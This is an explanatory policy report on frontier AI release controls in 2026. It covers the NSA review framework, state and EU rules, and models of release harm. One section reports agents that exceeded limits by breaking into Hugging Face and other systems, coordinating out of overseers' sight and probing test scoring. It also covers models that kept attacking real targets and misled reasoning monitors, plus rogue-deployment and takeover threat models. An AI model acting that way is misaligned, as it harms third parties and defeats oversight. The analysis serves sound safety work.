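| Safeguards above the threshold | Nothing specific |
| Decision-maker | The NSA director decides which models are covered; companies decide on release, according to the White House |
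| Review or withdrawal | No published rule |

The most important omission is safeguards. A model that crosses the threshold qualifies for an examination, but no public document explains what the examiners must find before the release can go ahead. If the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could tell whether officials wanted to examine its model, but still wouldn't know what would satisfy them.

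### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it solves 60. If a model solved 65, a developer that had seen the tasks could avoid review by training it to fail six of those, leaving its hacking ability almost intact. Without seeing the tasks, the developer would have to make the model worse at hacking in general. Attackers could also learn from a published benchmark, particularly if it included unfixed security flaws or methods known only to intelligence agencies.

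Officials also said the framework should stay secret because it will change as the technology develops. This is a weak reason, because companies often revise their own safety frameworks and publish each version. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Tech Policy Press similarly proposed that the government could keep technical details secret but should publish the kinds of ability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides.

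Classifying a benchmark also hides its faults from outsiders. OpenAI's older hacking exercises had become too easy, so the company chose 63 that an earlier model had rarely solved. Sol then scored 96.7% on the new set, so readers of the system card can see that it is now too easy to measure the strongest models well. A classified benchmark will go out of date just as quickly, but only the people who run it will know.

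The NSA could let outsiders partly check its reviews without revealing a test that is still in use. Before each review, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and threshold, as Anthropic did with its unreleased reports on software flaws. Once the tasks and threshold were obsolete, the NSA could release them, and anyone could confirm that officials had not changed the threshold after seeing a result. This would not show whether the threshold was sensible.

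Small developers have to plan a launch without knowing whether the review applies to them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which had seen a draft and sent back changes. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, which helps a small company with a nearly finished product but is less help to one still deciding what to build or how much time to allow before launch. Some open-model developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

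### Who checks the NSA?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised the division of roles. The NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that research centres that already do classified government work, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the models, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

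This is a practical way to verify a secret test, because the centres have secure buildings and cleared staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. They do depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA and would select the centres under the proposal, so they would be a better check on technical errors than on political pressure. An extra assessor would also take time, and the whole review is supposed to fit into 30 days.

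In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Some of the most informative independent results on GPT-5.6 came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, so a ban on sharing would deprive the public of that source of information about later models. The administration had still not published the framework when the article appeared on 13 October.

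It also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios. The Hugging Face breach exposed this gap. Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests that involved an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would therefore have come too late to prevent the breach.

### Public rules and the power to block a release

Other governments have published their rules, though few of these rules let officials stop a launch. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define acceptable risk in advance, to release a model only if its risks meet that definition, and to report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Each company therefore sets its own release criterion, but the European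 Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation of the New York law is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it covers. Illinois has passed a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could establish that a company broke its own release rule, which the public usually cannot do from a framework alone.

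As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
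| Order 14409 | In force, with a voluntary framework | None; developers may submit models | Not under the order itself |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Assess, reduce and report serious risks | Yes, it can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
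| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release of an advanced model | Yes, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | Yes |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the default most, because a company would have to wait for approval before releasing a model. OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6 unless officials found a way to stop it. Requiring approval would make a clear criterion more important, since a vague one would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

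Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would let the regulator block a model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards defining in advance when a model is safe enough. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while GPT-5.6 went from restricted preview to general release in 13 days.

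## Proposals for calculating when to release a model

In the cases so far, nobody published an estimate of how much harm a release would cause or how much a delay would prevent. Three papers from 2026 offer ways to calculate one or the other. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks under each form of release and compare it with a fixed limit. Commey calculates how long withholding a model delays attackers and how long it delays defenders. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how long defenders should have a model to themselves and how much they should pay if an attacker breaks in anyway.

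### Expected harm under each form of release

Expected harm is the average damage one would predict for a year. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate it as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from one success. They divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks by states on a whole country. They then choose values for each type so that the total comes to $500 billion a year. This is an outside estimate of worldwide damage, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it serves as the baseline without AI.

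The second input is uplift, which could mean more attempts, a higher success rate or more damage per success. Anterola and colleagues hold damage per success fixed and estimate the other two. The table shows their estimates for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, offered to the public through a service that does not filter requests.

| Type of attack | Yearly attempts without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
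|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
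| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four types of highly skilled attack | Varies | 2–5% | 1% or less | Varies | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

In the first row, the model leads to 16 million extra phishing attempts. If 12% of them succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Highly skilled attacks add very little harm because Anterola and colleagues assume that most newcomers who try them with the model's help will fail.

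The third input is exposure, which is how much of this harm a form of release allows, relative to the unfiltered public service. They set it at 2 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For trusted access, they assume that vetting lets through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers but 9% of the harm from the most skilled, who can pose as legitimate customers.

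| Form of release | Exposure | Added harm per year | Against a limit of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | Above |
| Public service without filters | 1 | $67.9 billion | Above |
| Public service with filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | Above |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | Below, if the exposure figures are right |
| Internal use | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion | Below |

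The rule is to allow a form of release only if the added harm stays below the limit. Anterola and colleagues concluded that, in June 2026, internal use was the only option that clearly met this rule for the most capable models. Trusted access might also meet it, but they would want independent audits to show that the vetting and monitoring work. Such an audit would need to show that the safeguards let through at most about 1.5% of the harm that unfiltered public access would cause ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion).

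### Which of these numbers are guesses

Only two of the inputs have much evidence behind them. One is the $500 billion total, though its confidence interval spans a factor of ten. The other is the 60% success rate against large firms, which comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the rate against real companies could be much lower. Anterola and colleagues got only 8.4% when they multiplied the estimated chances of success at each step of such an attack, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

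They acknowledge that they chose the other inputs themselves. The exposure figures matter most for trusted access. On the central figures, vetting lets through about 0.5% of the harm. If it let through 2%, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion and trusted access would fail too.

The weakest assumption is the number of extra attempts, because it determines the result for public release almost regardless of what the model can do. The formula gives $49.9 billion, nearly fifty times the limit, even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had sold to the public since February, failed in all ten of its attempts, so it too would have been far over the limit. Almost every capable model would fail this rule, so it is not much help in deciding which ones to release.

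The calculation also does not subtract harm that defenders could prevent with AI. Anterola and colleagues tested this by supposing that defenders could use AI to cancel out all the extra phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks. About $18 billion of added harm remained, so the conclusion about public release did not change. A more serious problem is that the baseline is a world without AI, so the formula counts harm that attackers could do with models already on sale. The marginal risk of one more release could be far smaller. The limit also fits poorly because it comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a very large number of small crimes.

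Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on the simulated network attack rather than on these dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the attack at least sometimes, given a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. To guard against a lucky result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough, so the open model Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would have crossed the threshold. The rule is still more useful than the dollar calculation because an outside laboratory could repeat the test and get a clear answer.

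The same method produces no number for biological weapons, because modern attempts at sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of N, P or h against past cases. Anterola and colleagues instead identify the missing information, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps with acquiring, preparing and spreading a pathogen.

For automated AI research, the proposed threshold depends on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A company's models would cross it if they improved at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier rate was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and the model stayed below the threshold. Anyone can check this from the published scores, but not whether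 AI caused the acceleration.

### Who withholding delays

Commey distinguishes three groups that withholding a model might delay. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy resold access or use a foreign model. Defenders include hospitals and volunteers who maintain software, and many of them lack those options. Opportunists would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

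The main inputs are the rates at which each group finds an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the model. Commey assumes that each rate, λ, is constant, so the average wait is 1/λ. He uses rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

To compare the groups over the long run, he gives less weight to access that comes later, using a discount rate ρ. If a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it, its discounted access is

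e^(−ρT) / ρ

The average of e^(−ρT) at a constant rate λ is λ / (λ + ρ), so the group's expected access is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Discounted access (A) increases with the rate at which a group finds substitutes (λ). Withholding a model therefore gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, A is 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for both groups under immediate release. Withholding thus reduces discounted access by 0.77 for adversaries and by 0.95 for the defenders it is meant to help.

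A decision-maker may care more about a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and this is also the share of full capability that release would add for that group. After one year, the figures are:

| Group | Rate per year | Already has a substitute | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
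| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on what each group would do with the model. Suppose that with full use of the model, sophisticated adversaries would cause 1 unit of harm a year and opportunists 0.2. Release would then add about 0.59 units of harm a year. Because release gives defenders only half of full capability, it would offset this harm only if their full use of the model would prevent about 1.2 units a year. If opportunists would cause 0.5 units instead of 0.2, defenders would have to prevent about 1.8.

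The ranking can also reverse. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release would add 82% of full capability to adversaries after a year and only 22% to defenders. Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model no longer affects what that state can do, so the developer needs another reason to withhold it, such as keeping it from opportunists.

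### Whether a head start is long enough

Developers can also give a model to selected defenders first and release it publicly later. This gives the defenders a real head start only if they deploy protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey calls the defenders' deployment rate μ and the length of the window τ.

At time t, defenders finish deploying at a rate of μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still lack a substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

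∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey gives an adversary rate of 0.95 and an illustrative deployment rate of 2.5 a year, which means defenders need about five months on average.

| Length of window | Calculation | Chance that defenders deploy in time |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.86)) | 42% |
| One year | 0.72 × (1 − e^(−3.45)) | 70% |

A longer window would add almost nothing, because even an endless one succeeds only 72% of the time, with adversaries finding a substitute first in the other cases. Installing fixes faster helps more. If defenders took two years on average to install fixes and adversaries took three months to find a substitute, a one-year window would succeed only 11% of the time. A developer planning a window should spend as much effort on getting fixes installed as on choosing the release date.

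In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) explain why defenders need a head start even when both sides have the same model. After finding a flaw, a defender has to build and test a fix, while an attacker only has to weaponise it. Suppose finding a flaw takes either side 10 days, fixing it takes 30 more, and weaponising it takes 5. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the defender's total falls from 40 days to 31, but the attacker's falls from 15 to 6.

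In their model, the developer chooses early access for defenders in 80–95% of simulated cases. This supports a window much more strongly than Commey's results do, but it depends on how accurate the inputs are, and those were estimates from language models. They were collected with a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of gathering expert estimates. Commey's model also allows adversaries to find their own substitutes during the window.

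Project Glasswing was a real window of this kind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large US firms that had early access with Chinese technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%.

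The fall in that share is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploited 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws before the programme and 14 of 2,800 afterwards, the share would drop from 1.4% to 0.5% with no reduction in attacks. The extra discoveries may still have removed flaws that attackers would have found later, and attackers do not seem to have used the disclosures as a guide. Mosk could see when companies issued fixes but not when users installed them, so even this study does not provide the deployment rate that Commey's formula requires.

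### Why no single policy wins

Commey combines these effects into one score for each policy, equal to its benefits minus its expected harm over time. Of the four policies he compares, the best at his starting values is to give defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. That period is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation.

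He then varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy came out best.

| Policy | Score at starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

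These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. When he widened them, it was best in 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards.

Controlled access does best when opportunists would do a lot of damage and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Open weights do best when many independent defenders would use the model productively. Removable safeguards are still worthwhile because opportunists may not bother to remove them, even though a skilled attacker will. If misuse is very low, the safeguards mainly get in the way of legitimate users.

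The weakest assumption is that open weights with safeguards bring more benefits unrelated to substitutes, such as privacy, competition and local control, than controlled access does. The starting values for these benefits are 0.34 a year for open weights with safeguards and 0.08 for controlled access. Commey varied the size of this advantage but never reversed it. Controlled access was the best option in 31.5% of combinations when the advantage was smallest and 6.5% when it was largest. Someone who thinks most people benefit from AI mainly through hosted services would start with very different numbers.

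His four policies also group all hosted services under controlled access, whether the customers are 50 vetted organisations or the general public. Anthropic chose between these two kinds of access when it withheld Mythos Preview and later released Fable 5 behind classifiers. Assessing that decision would require splitting controlled access into two policies with different numbers of defenders and different levels of misuse.

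### Staged access and liability

Defenders may not use the time they are given. Gans models a bank and an attacker that both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model before the attacker can use it, and what share of the damage from a breach the bank must pay for.

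Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. Higher liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair them soon will hurry to find one first. Suppose that moving from partial to full liability leads the bank to spend $5 million more on defence. If the attacker did not react, this would reduce expected damage by $8 million. If the attacker's extra effort cuts the reduction to $3 million, the change costs society $2 million more than it saves.

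A longer window weakens this objection because the bank can do more of its work while the attacker is still excluded. The best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the window gets longer, and full liability is best once the window is long enough. But a longer window also delays access for everyone else, so a shorter window with partial liability may be better if wide access is very valuable.

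Depending on the values, the best combination can involve withholding the model, staging access or releasing it immediately. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case for a shorter window, down to zero for immediate release. Withholding makes sense if the benefits of public access don't justify the breaches it enables. When AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the window need not be longer, plausibly because the bank also finishes its search sooner.

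The liability rule could improve a programme such as Project Glasswing. A developer could reasonably expect more from a bank that had six months of early access than from one that had two weeks. Full liability after two weeks might mostly cause an expensive race.

Gans's policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small enough. This is his weakest assumption, because Anthropic's scans of open-source software produced tens of thousands of candidate flaws. The model also assumes that the bank repairs its own software, but real banks depend on code that other companies and volunteers maintain. Making a bank pay more does not give those volunteers more time to write fixes. The results also do not directly support the SAFE AI Act's proposal to make AI developers liable, because Gans places the liability on the defender.

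### How quickly attackers find substitutes

Commey's rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are illustrative, and he acknowledges that nobody has measured the real ones. The nearest public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in July 2026 that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The 7-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5. AISI considered the second comparison weaker because it had fewer such simulations.

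If adversaries could always switch to an open model after 5.5 months on average, their substitution rate would be about 2.2 a year, more than twice Commey's. With the same deployment rate of 2.5, the chance that a one-year window succeeds would fall from 70% to 53%. Part of this fall comes from assuming a constant rate, under which a substitute is as likely to appear in the first week as in any later one. If the substitute instead arrived after exactly 5.5 months, defenders would deploy before it in 68% of cases. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much substitution times vary, as well as their average.

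Price also affects who can use a substitute. AISI compared costs on tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. At advertised prices, it estimated that each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Actual costs may differ. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals.

The 4-to-7-month lag may not apply to the strongest models. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon match the large advance Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On the browser-exploit test in which Kimi K3 scored 32%, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker could use Kimi K3 instead of a closed model to break into a weakly defended network, but it would be much less effective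 for building difficult exploits. Commey's model doesn't account for such partial substitutes, because it assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none. A release decision would need a separate rate for each dangerous ability.

Defenders can download open models on the same day as attackers, but they may find it harder to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, according to Commey. A state or a well-funded criminal group can afford these more easily than a small hospital can.

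Safeguards can also delay defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This supports Commey's concern that restrictions can block defenders when they most need help, although Hugging Face had an adequate substitute. Nobody has measured how often such refusals occur or how much time defenders lose to them.

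The clearest evidence that criminals use substitutes came in November 2026, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It describes attacks in which AI agents do much of the work, using software originally designed for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency largely attributed their lower cost to the wide availability of this software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission.

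The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Withholding a model with Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits would therefore have done little to prevent these attacks. For simple attacks at least, the report also casts doubt on Commey's assumption that opportunists rarely find substitutes. Resold access makes the exposure figures of Anterola and colleagues harder to trust, because a developer can vet every customer and still not know who is using the model.

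## Harm before release and the case against delay

Release controls apply when a company is about to give outsiders access to a model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which no release rule covered. Anterola and colleagues had estimated that internal use adds almost no harm, but they counted only potential misuse by criminals. If a model can also do harm while only the company is using it, delaying its public release leaves that part of the danger in place. Some people think such delays make matters worse.

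### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them on isolated machines without the safeguards it puts on public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models reached the internet and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July, also took part.

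The attackers were agents, copies of a model that act on their own through software tools. OpenAI had given them separate tasks, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because the target was a real company, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

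OpenAI (2026) initially said the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could pass their answers off as honest. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to get past, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

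The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also used four accounts on four other services and gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after a security alert on 19 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what that activity meant.

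OpenAI then paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring using what it knew about this incident, so the next one may be harder to catch.

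### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins, all during hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

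| Model | What it did | Harm | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it within about an hour; the model used one security company's credentials to get further into its systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
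| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Stopped, once it decided the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic had stopped all its hacking evaluations the day it found the first suspicious runs. It has since added monitors to its tests to block dangerous actions as they happen, and set requirements for outside testing partners.

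In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. It withdrew that judgement in September. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this serious.

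In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that monitors which read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the original incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify everything as unreal. This is a problem for OpenAI too, since it relies heavily on similar monitoring. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

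A third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), appeared on 9 October and covered milder cases. Models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one of them, on 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to think up and perform tasks on random webpages. It had banned logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not submitting forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything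 Destructive*, 2026). The police told the Associated Press that they learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, and then found that their system had marked it as spam (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic changed its training and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

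### Why a release rule would not have helped

Neither OpenAI's research model nor Anthropic's was ever a candidate for release, so a release rule would never have applied to them. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale. The US government had just reviewed Sol for release, but the review didn't cover how OpenAI ran it in tests.

The other Claude models were taking tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. A good release criterion requires such tests, with the safeguards removed, so a stricter release rule would probably have led to more runs of this kind. Both companies also reported that the public versions of their models were safer. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in the three July cases. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the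 test by a factor of more than 100.

A rule that could have prevented the break-ins would have to apply before testing starts, regardless of who will eventually get the model. It might require confirmation that the test machines are cut off from the internet, live monitoring of every run, and a named person with the power to stop a run.

### Four dangers that precede release

METR had warned about this in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which compares tests before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Car and toy tests work because these products mainly endanger the people who buy and use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR named three ways this could happen: theft, misuse by insiders and misaligned action by the model. A fourth, the use of a model to build its successor,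 has become more prominent since.

Theft becomes possible as soon as the weights exist. A company can end the harm from using a model by stopping that use or closing a public service, but this doesn't remove the risk of theft, so METR considered training to be the least reversible step. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. Withholding a model may make theft more attractive, because a would-be thief cannot buy access. Even the stricter security standard for Opus 4 did not cover theft by every state or insider.

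Employees might also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR doubted that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. The 2026 disclosures are about what models did on their own, so they provide no evidence on how likely employee misuse is. But a long delay increases this danger most directly, since only insiders and their chosen partners have the model during the delay.

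The third threat model is an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes during internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of catastrophe through such sabotage. But for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they used internally. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. The Hugging Face agents later came fairly close to a rogue deployment. They were working on a test that OpenAI had started, but their joint project was their own, and OpenAI did not know of it for days.

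In the last threat model, a company uses one model to design and train the next, and a hidden fault in the first may carry over to the second before anyone outside the company has used either. In the extreme case, AI does all the research and people can no longer check it.

METR proposed that companies test models before wide internal use, forecast their abilities before training, monitor how staff and agents use them, secure the weights, and tell the public how they make these decisions. It still considered tests before release necessary. Companies have followed some of its advice, at least after accidents. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its own incidents for an initial eight weeks. But outside access still depends on the company's goodwill. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted that the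 METR agreement became public a day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute.

### The argument against delaying release

METR wanted more safety work before release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, goes further. Its author tentatively recommends that nobody delay a public release without also slowing development and internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* is mainly about two catastrophes, a takeover by a misaligned AI system and a takeover by a small group of people using AI. The argument has five premises:

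1. Companies use each model internally to help build a more capable one, which they later release. At some point in this cycle, a model will be capable of taking over once it is public.
2. The goals of that model depend on the model that did the research behind it. The decisive moment is therefore when a company lets a model automate its research, which happens in internal use.
3. By the time the dangerous model is ready for release, it is probably too late to stop it. The model may be able to appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition will also push the company to release something so useful.
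4. Delaying release while internal work continues widens the gap between what the company has and what the public has. The public then understands less about AI and has less time to react, and power is concentrated in fewer hands.
5. Public release has benefits that matter for survival. Outside researchers can study better models and use them for safety research, and many more people can use them to work out what is true and to coordinate.

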